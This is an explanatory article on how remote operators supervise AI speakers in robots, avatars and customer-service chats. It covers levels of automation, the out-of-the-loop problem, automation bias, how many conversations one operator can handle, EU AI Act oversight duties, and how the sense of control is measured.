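# Supervising an AI in Conversation: The Remote Operator's Role and Sense of Control

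## What a remote operator does when an AI holds the conversation

A *remote operator* is a person who oversees a conversation from another place while an AI system does some or all of the talking. The system, called the *AI speaker*, converses through a robot, an on-screen character, a voice line or a chat window. The *user* is the customer, visitor or patient who talks with it. The operator watches or listens over a network and can intervene, for instance by speaking through the robot or correcting a sentence before the user receives it. Researchers call a robot or on-screen character a *semi-autonomous avatar* if it speaks by itself part of the time and for the operator the rest of the time.

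The largest samples come from contact centres. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, followed 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform in China. About half of them supervised an AI that chatted with customers. In a setting closer to counselling, *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes a screen character that listens to people talk, with an operator ready to take over. Researchers have also tried supervised robots as shop assistants and tour guides, and plan to use them in clinics and schools.

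### Why there is an operator at all

A chatbot that lacks an answer may make up a company policy, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers now make the firm bear the cost. In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a man booking a flight after his grandmother's death that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's employees later told him that he could not. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and, as CTV News reported, awarded him $650.88. Chatbots can also give customers dangerous or illegal advice. According to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots*, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings had to tighten its assistant after it gave step-by-step instructions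 for replacing the plug on an extension cord, which is illegal in Queensland without a licence.

In August 2024, Alibaba's AI handled 11,069 chats under supervision and finished 35.0 percent of them without a human taking over. It was given only standardized questions, which made up less than a tenth of the company's chats. Newer language models (the programs that generate an AI speaker's text) would probably finish more of these chats alone. Some firms will still need people on hand. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that a Californian rule taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require a business to try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back.

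Alibaba had too few service workers to handle every chat themselves, with about 38,000 for more than 380 million daily users. The workers in the experiment already held about three chats at once and could not also watch every AI chat, so the company added an algorithm that flagged the chats most likely to fail. Chats that the AI finished alone took 64.6 percent less time than comparable chats with a human, but those that a worker had to finish because the problem was beyond the AI's abilities took 19.1 percent longer. Supervision therefore saves time only if the AI completes enough chats by itself. At Alibaba it did, and the average length of the chats open to the AI fell by 16.8 percent, but customers also rated those chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

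### From speaking every word to reading the log

A remote operator can do all the talking, none of it, or take one of several roles in between. An invented exchange shows how these roles differ. A customer asks the robot at a shop's service desk whether she can get a refund for a kettle she bought five weeks ago. The shop gives refunds for thirty days and after that offers an exchange. Unless the operator intervenes, the AI will tell her that she has ninety days to get a refund.

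| Arrangement | Who chooses the words | Who chooses the moment of the answer | Who can stop the AI speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking every word (manual control) | Operator | Operator | Operator, by staying silent |
| Choosing among offered utterances | AI writes, operator picks | Operator | Operator, by picking none |
| Approving or editing drafts (approval) | AI writes, operator may rewrite | Operator | Operator, by rejecting the draft |
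| Setting goals | AI, within the operator's instruction | AI | Operator, by changing the instruction before the AI speaks |
| Taking over when prompted | AI until the takeover, then operator | AI until the takeover, then operator | Operator, usually after a prompt |
| Passive monitoring | AI, unless the operator steps in | AI, unless the operator steps in | Operator, on noticing the error in time |
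| Review afterwards | AI | AI | Nobody during the conversation |

Under manual control, the operator hears the question, knows the rule and offers the exchange. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes a robot controlled this way. A camera on its chest streams video to the operator, and its mouth moves in time with the operator's voice, which comes from its speaker. Even under manual control, a machine may do part of the work. In the same set-up, a second, autonomous robot joins the conversation to support the operator, and a language model writes that robot's replies from a transcript of what everyone has said. The Osaka roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro has built androids that look like him. According to Ishiguro, Ueno and Tachibana (2025), in *Cybernetic Avatar*, these androids move their lips and head and change their facial expression automatically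 while the operator supplies the voice.

An operator may choose between replies that the AI suggests, such as one that promises a refund and another that offers an exchange. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer support system in which the software looks up relevant knowledge and shows a human agent two replies. The agent marks which is better, whether to adopt it and what information is missing, and this feedback is used to train the model. If both replies wrongly promise ninety days, the operator has to discard them and write another.

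In approval mode, the operator receives a single draft, changes "ninety" to "thirty" and sends it. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) compared service software from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow and found six modes of working, including approval. In Salesforce's version, the operator can send the draft with one click or edit it first. The study used public documents, mostly the vendors' own, so its modes tell us much more about what the software permits than about how contact centres use it.

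The operator sets a goal, for example by typing "no refund after thirty days, offer an exchange", and the AI speaker chooses the wording. Ishiguro and colleagues describe an operator who either gives the main points of a speech, which the avatar turns into words, voice and movement, or gives only an instruction.

With prompted takeover, the AI speaker begins alone and the system alerts the operator when it detects trouble. In the attentive listening system, the alert includes the reason for the request. The operator can also see the user on video, the conversation so far and a bar showing how long the user has been silent. One click on a microphone button lets the operator speak through the character, and another hands the conversation back. In text chats, the trigger is often a confidence score. Wulf and colleagues report that ServiceNow's chatbot switches to a fallback routine or a live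 agent when its confidence that it has understood the request drops below about 60 percent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar handover at low confidence. This is a weak safeguard in the kettle example, because a question about a refund is easy to understand. The score stays high, and the wrong answer goes out without any alert to the operator.

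In passive monitoring, the operator has to notice the AI's mistakes. Salesforce's software shows supervisors live transcripts with flags for the customer's mood and lets them transfer a chat to a human when they see fit. The operator has to catch the word "ninety", perhaps among several conversations, before the customer leaves. If the operator reviews the conversation only afterwards, the customer has already gone home with a false promise. The operator finds it in the log that evening and corrects the AI speaker's instructions, which helps the next customer.

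Workplaces mix these arrangements. An Alibaba worker could watch the AI's chats and take over, with or without an alert from the algorithm, while personally writing every message to other customers. Engineers have long placed such arrangements on numbered scales of automation, but a single number poorly describes a job that combines several of them.

### Being in control and feeling in control

*Actual control* is the operator's ability to change what the AI speaker says or does. The *sense of control* is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Psychologists call it the sense of agency and measure it with questionnaires and timing tasks. When the operator speaks every word, the two mostly match. The kettle example shows how they can differ.

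Suppose the software shows the operator a correct draft reply with buttons marked Approve and Reject, but sends the draft after three seconds whatever the operator does. The operator presses Approve just before the three seconds are up, the robot speaks and the customer nods. The operator feels that they answered the customer, but they had no control over the answer because pressing Reject would have changed nothing.

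In the second system, the operator passively monitors the conversation and has a stop button that works immediately. The AI speaker's instructions have been corrected, and it gives the right answer about the kettle, as it has given right answers all afternoon. The operator has not touched the button since lunch. They could have stopped the answer at any word, but may still feel that they only watched it happen on a screen. A manager who asks only whether operators feel in control would be pleased with the first system and worried by the second, even though the second is safer for the customer.

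A working stop button also does little for an operator who has lost track of the conversation. A person who only monitors automation loses track of the situation and recovers poorly when the automation fails. Human factors researchers, who first worried about this in aircraft cockpits, call it the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then had the program fail. Poorer awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the task to passively taking in information. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation,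 in which person and computer share the work, as a way to keep operators involved. In the shop, an operator called in halfway through has to find out what the customer bought, when she bought it and what the robot has already promised her, all while she waits. The size of the effect may differ between navigation and conversation.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even an operator who is paying attention. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies and distinguishes two errors that result from it. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong suggestion, here by approving the draft with "ninety days" without opening the refund policy. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because no alert came, and lets the same sentence pass on the monitoring screen.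 Earlier reviews summarized in the paper found that mental overload and output that is hard to check make the bias more likely. Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A more accurate system can make it worse, because people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.

These two problems call for different arrangements. Wulf and colleagues argue that approval requires the most vigilance per message, monitoring requires less but without a break, and prompted takeover requires almost none until a short burst of hard work. The ranking is plausible, but they reached it by reasoning, without measuring any operators.

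### Avatars that act as the operator would wish

Ishiguro wants each operator to handle more conversations at once (engineers call the number that one person can handle the *fan-out*). He leads a project on *cybernetic avatars*, which are remotely operated robots or computer-generated characters combined with AI. The project is part of Japan's Moonshot research programme, which began in 2020 and has goals for 2050. He imagines a teacher running many avatars at once. The avatars would give routine instruction by themselves, and the teacher would speak through one of them when a pupil asked something unexpected. Doctors would carry out simple examinations in patients' homes in the same way.

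Ishiguro says the avatars must act by themselves but in line with the operator's intentions. He calls this *jizai*, a Japanese word he translates as "free". At the service desk, a *jizai* avatar would offer the customer an exchange because the operator would have done so. It would also bend the rule for a loyal customer if the operator would have, but this is harder because nobody has told the avatar what the operator would do in that case.

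Ishiguro and colleagues list five stages by which an intention can reach an avatar. The operator first conveys voice and facial expression, then voice alone, then only the main points, then only instructions. At the fifth stage, the avatar infers what the operator wants by observing their behaviour. They acknowledge that the avatar's actions at this last stage largely reflect its own intention, that the user's intentions also matter, and that how to mediate between them is an open problem. *Jizai* is therefore an aim, and it differs from both kinds of control because an avatar that guesses correctly gives the operator the outcome they wanted even though they didn't cause it and may not feel that they did.

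### What researchers build now

The fullest survey of robots that run on language models is *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 86 studies, many from 2024 and 2025, selected from 904 database records. It excludes text chatbots, so it doesn't cover contact centres. It sorts the robots into teleoperated, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous, and researchers use all three.

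Teleoperation lets researchers study how users respond where autonomy is not yet feasible. For example, an experimenter may approve each generated reply before the robot speaks it. In semi-autonomous systems, a person guards against stalled conversations, unsuitable replies and physical danger. They may move a stuck task forward, correct the robot as it works or select from the material it generates. Some of these studies use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person plays part of the machine. Fully autonomous robots produce their own dialogue and behaviour in real time while researchers observe what users do. Wang, Xu and colleagues recommend shared control or a human in the loop for high-stakes settings, but note that very detailed control by users can make a robot seem more like a tool than a partner.

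The review's classes are coarser than the range in the table. The review counts approving an AI's words as teleoperation, so the label "teleoperated" can cover operators with very different jobs. In many of these studies, the overseer is a member of the research team who keeps an experiment running, not an employee with a queue of customers. That may be why the review's nine categories of evaluation measure include the user's experience, the robot's perceived intelligence and mental workload, but none covers an operator's sense of control.

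## Theories of how to divide a conversation between operator and machine

Engineers divided work between remote operators and machines long before machines could hold a conversation. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. Most later theories either build on its ten-level scale or criticize it. The scale runs from the lowest level, where the person decides and the computer only carries out the decision, to the highest, where the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The right-hand column below applies each level to the customer with the five-week-old kettle and the AI speaker that has the refund period wrong.

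| Level | What the computer does | At the service desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | Operator types the exchange offer and the robot reads it aloud |
| 2 | Lists the options | Screen shows "refund", "exchange" and "repair" |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | Screen recommends the refund |
| 4 | Picks an action, which the person may or may not carry out | AI writes "ninety days" and the operator decides whether to say it |
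| 5 | Picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | Robot speaks when the operator clicks Approve |
| 6 | Picks an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | Robot speaks after a countdown unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it | Robot answers and the transcript appears on the operator's screen |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports it if asked | Operator has to open the transcript |
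| 9 | Does the whole job and reports it if its program selects the case | Operator sees only flagged conversations |
| 10 | Also settles whether to do the job at all | Robot may answer, stay silent or alert nobody |

A system that sends a draft only if the operator approves it is at level 5. A system with an Approve button that sends the draft after three seconds, whatever the operator does, looks like level 5 but works like level 7.

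The step from level 6 to level 7 matters more in conversation than under water, because a robot can't take back a promise the customer has heard, whereas a mechanical arm can often let go of the wrong object. Level 6 is the highest level at which the operator can prevent a mistake. Above it, the levels differ mainly in how much the operator finds out, which affects whether they can correct the answer before the customer leaves.

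### Four functions in a single turn

The ten levels mostly describe who decides, but a speaker also has to hear the question, make sense of it and say something. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each one to a different degree.

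| Function | In the kettle conversation | If the operator does it | If the machine does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Hear the question, find the purchase | Listens and looks up the receipt | Transcribes speech and retrieves the order |
| Analysing it | Compare five weeks with the thirty-day rule | Reads the refund policy | Displays "outside refund period" |
| Deciding | Refuse the refund, offer an exchange | Chooses the answer | Chooses the answer |
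| Acting | Put the answer into words and say it | Speaks through the robot | Writes and speaks the sentence |

The shop could automate everything except the decision. The screen would show the date of purchase and the rule, the operator would click "exchange", and the robot would word the reply. Ishiguro's operator, who gives an avatar only the main points of a speech, automates little besides the action. In a takeover, an operator who was performing none of the four functions can suddenly have to perform all of them at once.

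The functions also depend on one another. If the speech recogniser turns "five weeks" into "five days" and the operator reads only the transcript, they will grant a refund that the shop doesn't give. The operator still makes the decision, but bases it on an error in an earlier function. This is a small example of Parasuraman and colleagues' warning that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

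In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) examined which function is most worth automating. They tested their own scale of levels of automation, which assigns monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it to the person, the computer or both. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes drift towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they reached it. There were too many boxes to clear, so the students needed a strategy.

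Participants dealt with considerably more boxes when the computer only helped carry out their choices than when they did everything by hand. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies. Whether the person or the computer made the final selection had no significant effect.

If this carried over to conversation, it would favour an AI that voices the operator's instruction over one that offers a menu of replies. The analogy is distant, because clearing a box takes only a moment, while a good draft can save an operator a minute of typing.

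### Who starts an intervention and who ends it

A single level number doesn't show the rules for when the operator steps in. In the attentive listening system with takeover prompts, the operator clicks to join the conversation and clicks again to hand it back. In the three-user prototype from *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations* (Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues, 2021), the software decides once a minute whether to switch a user to the operator or back again. Both systems rate high on the scale while the AI talks and low while the operator does, so their level numbers could be identical even though only the first lets the operator choose when to step in.

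The scale also covers only the operator and the machine, leaving out the customer. None of its ten levels allows for a customer asking for a human, as the Californian rule on chatbots assumes may happen. The car industry's six-level scale has a similar gap. It specifies when a driver must be ready to take over, but Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that it needs extending to cover the person who helps a driverless car remotely.

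Some practitioners have stopped using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written fixed levels into their cockpit policies. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off separately, so the combinations don't fall into a single order from less to more automation. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

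Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who had reviewed the levels and found their predictions imprecise. They say he still defends the levels as handy and as the best that researchers can offer designers, and that he wants finer-grained versions. They answer that after 65 years of unreliable predictions, the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep a theory. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defends the approach, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

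The levels are still useful as a vocabulary for describing conversations. They distinguish a system that waits for approval from one that speaks unless somebody objects, a difference that a vendor's brochure may blur. An expanded version could also specify who may take over each function and who may give it back. That would answer the objection about interventions, but the result would be a grid of rules that a single label such as "level 6" could not summarize.

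### When the automation fails

The strongest claim based on the levels is the prediction that more automation improves performance while everything works but worsens it when the automation fails, because the person is by then out of the loop. Kaber and Endsley describe three roles in which this happens. A supervisor watches what the computer does and steps in after an error, a monitor scans for one critical event, and a *passive information processor* accepts or rejects what another controller proposes.

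That last role is close to approval. An operator who approves every sentence before the customer hears it could still be out of the loop by this account, since they no longer plan or compose anything. Kaber and Endsley illustrate the danger with a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The crew didn't notice the fault until the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet. An AI's fluent replies might similarly hide that it has misunderstood the customer.

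In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept. A 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning examine closely, tested the prediction more widely, using 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions from least to most automated and ranked the results, counting differences that weren't significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

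| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the prediction, although the workload result was borderline and inconsistent across experiments. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is among the stronger cases, with −0.84 for both awareness and working by hand after the failure.

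The analysts also looked at six experiments in which the automation went from helping people understand the situation to helping them choose or carry out an action. In these, the benefit in routine work rose to +0.68 and the correlation after failure fell to −0.90. For a service desk, this would make the step from "outside refund period" to "tell her she can have an exchange" the risky one. The −0.90 deserves caution because the individual results imply that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Tau also uses only rankings, so it gives the direction of an effect but not its size, and a one-second delay in recovery could produce the same figure as a one-minute delay.

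Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Among air traffic controllers, the correlation was zero on every measure. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine work, but that experiment has no score for what happened after a failure. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own simulator study, licensed nuclear operators became more aware of the situation as automation increased.

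They accept that the prediction may hold for simple tasks that people learn in a few hours. A new employee who watches a refund robot after a morning's training is probably more like the students than the nuclear operators, but this may not be true of an experienced counsellor supervising a listening system. None of these experiments involved a conversation.

Remote driving adds the problem of boredom. As early as 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Mutzenich and colleagues report that Waymo's self-driving cars drove 1.45 million miles in California in 2019 and recorded 110 *disengagements*, in which the car handed over to a trained human. At one disengagement every 13,182 miles and an average speed of 30 miles an hour, a person watching a single car would wait about 440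 hours, or eleven working weeks, between them.

Firms can fill this idle time by assigning each operator several vehicles, and Mutzenich and colleagues note that one operator per car would be uneconomic anyway. But the operator then knows less about each vehicle and has to work out from cameras and sensors what a driver in the seat would already know. An operator called into the kettle conversation starts in the same position, because they didn't see the customer's face when the robot promised her a refund.

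Some operators of driverless vehicles avoid part of this problem by never driving. At Nissan, operators draw a path around an obstacle and the car follows it. In Bryan, Texas, an operator authorises a stopped shuttle to start again. Mutzenich and colleagues say that giving such instructions requires only basic training and carries less risk of error than taking the controls. An operator who has just joined a conversation might likewise do better to type an instruction than to start speaking at once. The AI speaker would still have to explain why its answer had changed.

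### How many conversations one operator can handle

Engineers estimate *fan-out* from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a conversation goes well without the operator, and *interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Suppose each conversation runs for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help. While the first one runs alone, the operator has time to help four others for 10 seconds each. Then the first needs help again. Counting that first conversation gives the formula:

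fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 40 ÷ 10 + 1 = 5

Kawahara and colleagues also estimate that one person can serve five customers at a time, in what they call "an extremely simple scenario" where the system automates 80 percent of the dialogue. The two estimates agree because 10 seconds of help in every 50 is 20 percent of a conversation, so five conversations take up all of one person's time.

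Five customers who each need the operator a fifth of the time fill the operator's shift exactly only if they take turns. If they need help independently of one another, the chance that nobody needs it at a given moment is 0.8 to the fifth power, so the operator is idle 33 percent of the time. Exactly one customer needs help 41 percent of the time. For the remaining 26 percent, two or more need help at once, and the operator can't attend to them all.

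Even this is optimistic, because it ignores the queue. A customer who has to wait still needs help a few seconds later, when another customer may too. In the last two columns below, requests wait in line, and neglect and interaction times follow exponential distributions with means of 40 and 10 seconds, a common simplification in queueing theory.

| Conversations | Two or more need help at once, ignoring the queue | Two or more need help at once, with a queue | Average wait for the operator |
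|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 10% | 21% | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 18% | 38% | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 26% | 55% | 12 seconds |

Twelve seconds is a long time in a spoken conversation. Kawahara's prototype treated ten seconds of silence from a user as a sign that the conversation had broken down. A driverless car can usually stop while it waits for help, although Mutzenich and colleagues point out that stopping in a line of traffic has its own risks. An AI that is talking to someone has no equivalent way to wait. Kawahara and colleagues want it to keep chatting until the operator is free, which may suit somebody who came to talk. A customer who wants a refund will probably notice if the robot switches to small talk, but if it stays on the subject of refunds, it may repeat its mistake. Pauses are less of a problem in text chat because people expect to wait while the other side types,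 which may be part of the reason Alibaba's workers could hold about three chats at once.

These figures rest on assumptions that make it look easier for an operator to handle several conversations. The formula leaves out the time the operator needs to catch up. If they need 10 seconds to read the conversation before 10 seconds of talking, interaction time doubles and fan-out drops from five to three. Kawahara and colleagues therefore want the system to summarize the conversation at each handover. The calculation also assumes that problems arise independently. If the manufacturer recalls the kettle, all five customers may ask about it within the same minute, and the AI speaker will fail with all of them for the same reason.

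The assumption that matters most for safety is that the AI speaker asks for help when it needs it. Kawahara and colleagues note that many AI systems don't recognize their own errors. The wrong answer about the kettle produces no request, so the formula counts it as neglect time, when the AI is assumed to need no help. To catch such errors, an operator has to spend their idle time reading transcripts. With five conversations, the queue cuts that time from a third of the shift to a fifth. With three, the operator is still idle for 45 percent of the shift.

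### What a supervisor needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively. The person needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

The false Approve button gives the operator no causal power. A working stop button does, but the operator still lacks access to the facts if the screen doesn't show the refund policy or if four other customers are waiting. Self-control, the operator's ability to act on their own judgement, can weaken with tiredness late in a shift. The operator's intentions depend partly on the employer. A contact centre that pays per finished chat gives its operators a reason to approve doubtful drafts.

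These conditions also show why a position on the ten-level scale isn't enough to judge whether oversight works. Approval lets the operator veto any sentence, but the veto protects customers little if drafts arrive faster than a person can check them. In that case, an operator who only monitors, with two conversations and the policy open on the screen, may protect them better.

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, the overseer must be able to understand what it can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation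 using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and admission to education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as certain medical devices.

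A robot that answers questions about kettles would normally fall outside Article 14. Kawahara and colleagues also propose their avatars for job and college admission interviews, and an AI speaker that assessed applicants would probably fall within it. The Act sets no limit on how many interviews one person may oversee at once, but a firm that gave each interviewer five at once would have to show that a stop button still allows effective oversight when the interviewer is busy with another applicant.

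## What the sense of control is and how it is measured

An interviewer who supervises five conversations and has a working stop button has some actual control over them, but may not feel in control of any. Psychologists measure this feeling in several ways, mostly developed in experiments with buttons, tones and light bulbs. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) divides it into two layers. *Body agency* is the feeling of controlling one's own body, which healthy people rarely lose. *External agency* is the feeling of controlling events outside the body, and it changes more easily. An operator who presses a button to have the AI greet a customer will seldom doubt that they moved their own finger, but may well doubt that they caused the greeting.

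### How the feeling arises

According to the *comparator model*, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the person will see, hear and feel as a result, then compares the prediction with what the senses deliver. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the result, and the feeling weakens if they don't. The same kind of prediction may explain why people can't tickle themselves, since a touch the brain expects feels fainter than a touch from somebody else.

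The model works well for the body but less well for outside events. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people heard instructions for movements just before another person carried them out. The listeners felt some control over the movements, although their own brains had sent no command. A rival account, *apparent mental causation*, explains this feeling as an inference. People judge whether they caused something from what they were thinking beforehand, what happened next and what else could have caused it.

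Suppose the operator at the service desk has a button marked "greet", and the AI speaker chooses the words. The operator can predict the click exactly and knows the robot will soon say something friendly, but can't predict which words it will use. An operator who speaks through the robot knows every word in advance. With the button there is much less to compare, and the two accounts sometimes disagree about what the operator will feel.

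| What happens | On the comparator model | On the inferential account |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses "greet" and the robot says "Good afternoon" at once | Rough match, so some sense of control | Intention and outcome agree, so a strong sense of control |
| Operator presses "greet" and the robot says "We close in ten minutes" | Timing matches but the words don't, so a weaker sense | The AI is the obvious cause of the words, so a weak sense |
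| Operator presses "greet" and the robot greets the customer four seconds later | Timing doesn't match, so a weaker sense | Outcome is still the intended one, so a fairly strong sense |
| Robot greets the customer just before the operator would have pressed | No command, so no sense of control | The thought came first and fits the outcome, so possibly some |

When the robot announces closing time, the operator may feel that they made it speak without feeling that they were speaking themselves. A researcher won't know which feeling the answer refers to if they ask only how much control the operator had.

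*My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (Mariano, Stanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a *cue integration theory* that combines the two accounts. The theory distinguishes an immediate feeling of agency, which depends mainly on signals from the body and senses, from a considered judgement of agency, which depends more on beliefs and context. The operator gets almost no bodily signals about the robot's choice of words, so beliefs and context probably matter more here than in most laboratory tasks.

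Wen and colleagues consider the person's goal especially important. People feel strongly in control if they achieve what they intended, even when the details of the movement differ from what they predicted. An operator could then feel in control of a greeting the AI worded, as long as it was the kind they wanted. The same tendency would let operators take credit for good answers they had little to do with.

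### Ratings and questionnaires

The simplest way to measure the sense of control is to ask people about it, using yes-or-no questions or rating scales that usually have five, seven or nine points. In Mariano and colleagues' experiments, people pressed a button that switched on a virtual light bulb and rated each press from 1, "not at all caused by me", to 5, "entirely caused by me". The researchers averaged each person's ratings for each condition and compared the averages.

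People who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each a different rating, even if they feel equally in control in all of them. Wen and colleagues suspect this happens in many studies that delay the effect of a person's action. Ratings in these studies fall as the delay grows, although people still recognize that they caused the effect. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* raises the related worry that people give the answer they think the researcher wants. Operators may have a stronger reason to do this when they rate a system their employer has just bought.

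In *Initial Validation of the Teleoperator-Avatar Robot Interaction Scale (TARX)*, Banks, Harper and Bowman tested a questionnaire for remote robot operators, based on an earlier one about video-game players and their characters. The operator rates 15 statements, which form four dimensions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages below come from 141 students who controlled a robotic arm on the other side of a screen. A webcam tracked each student's hand, and the arm copied its movements to sort coloured balls, sign a name and shake hands with a researcher.

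| Dimension | What it covers | Example statement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational closeness | Emotional attachment to the robot | "I felt very close to the robot." | 2.75 |
| Anthropomorphic autonomy | Seeing the robot as a being with its own mind | "The robot was autonomous and acted on its own." | 2.00 |
| Critical concern | Attention to errors and inconsistencies around the robot | "I concentrated on inconsistencies in the robot's environment." | 4.92 |
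| Sense of control | Feeling in charge of what the robot does | "I was in charge of what the robot did." | 5.14 |

A statistical test of how the answers grouped together supported the four dimensions. Students who felt more in control also found the task less mentally and physically demanding. Banks and colleagues didn't vary how much control the students had, so finding the arm easy to use may have made students feel in control, rather than the other way around.

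The scale would need changes before researchers could use it with an AI speaker. The arm had no autonomy, so a student who agreed that it "acted on its own" was attributing a mind to it, whereas an operator who agreed with the same statement about an AI speaker would be correct. The statement "I affected the robot directly" already fitted poorly with the other three sense-of-control statements, and an operator who types an instruction and leaves the wording to the AI would find it even harder to answer.

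*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) measures a person's sense of control over life in general. It has 13 statements, selected from an original 36, and people rate each from 1 to 7. Six statements, such as "I am in full control of what I do", form the positive part, and seven, such as "My actions just happen without my intention", form the negative part. *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* (Bart, Wenke and Rieger, 2023) describes a high score on the negative part as feeling existentially helpless. The two parts give separate scores, and the correlation between them was only −0.39 in the first sample, so a person can score high or low on both.

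Tapal and colleagues retested 91 people after two months and found correlations of 0.78 for the positive part and 0.74 for the negative part. The scale is stable enough to measure lasting beliefs, but for the same reason it is poorly suited to comparing a morning of approving drafts with an afternoon of monitoring. A researcher could use it beforehand to check that two groups of operators don't already differ. Much of the work on semi-autonomous avatars is Japanese, and Xu, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring general sense of agency*, found the same two parts in a Japanese version with 8,237 people. One negative statement, about feeling like "a remote controlled robot", might confuse people whose job is to control robots.

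### More control without higher ratings

*A Sense of Urgency on the Sense of Agency* (You, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) tested in virtual reality whether people who can move more of an avatar give higher ratings of control, as they would if ratings followed actual control. The study had three groups, with 57 people in all after exclusions. One group could turn only the avatar's head, another could also move its torso, and the third could move its head, torso and arms. Everyone spent five minutes moving the avatar in front of a virtual mirror, then did a colour-naming test and answered two agency questionnaires, one with six statements from earlier studies and one with two.

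Neither questionnaire showed a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.38 and p = 0.27). The participants' sense of *embodiment*, the feeling that they and the avatar were one, did differ. The group with full control scored 54 on average and the head-and-torso group 40, while the head-only group didn't differ significantly from either. You et al. had expected the questionnaires to miss the difference in control, and concluded that such questionnaires may not measure agency properly.

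They suggest that people rated their control against what they had been led to expect. Participants in the head-only group knew they could move only the head. If it moved when they turned their own, they may have felt they had all the control they had been promised. Operators might do the same. Someone whose job is to press a stop button could report complete control because the button always works, while an operator who edits every draft might give a lower rating out of annoyance at one that went out too early.

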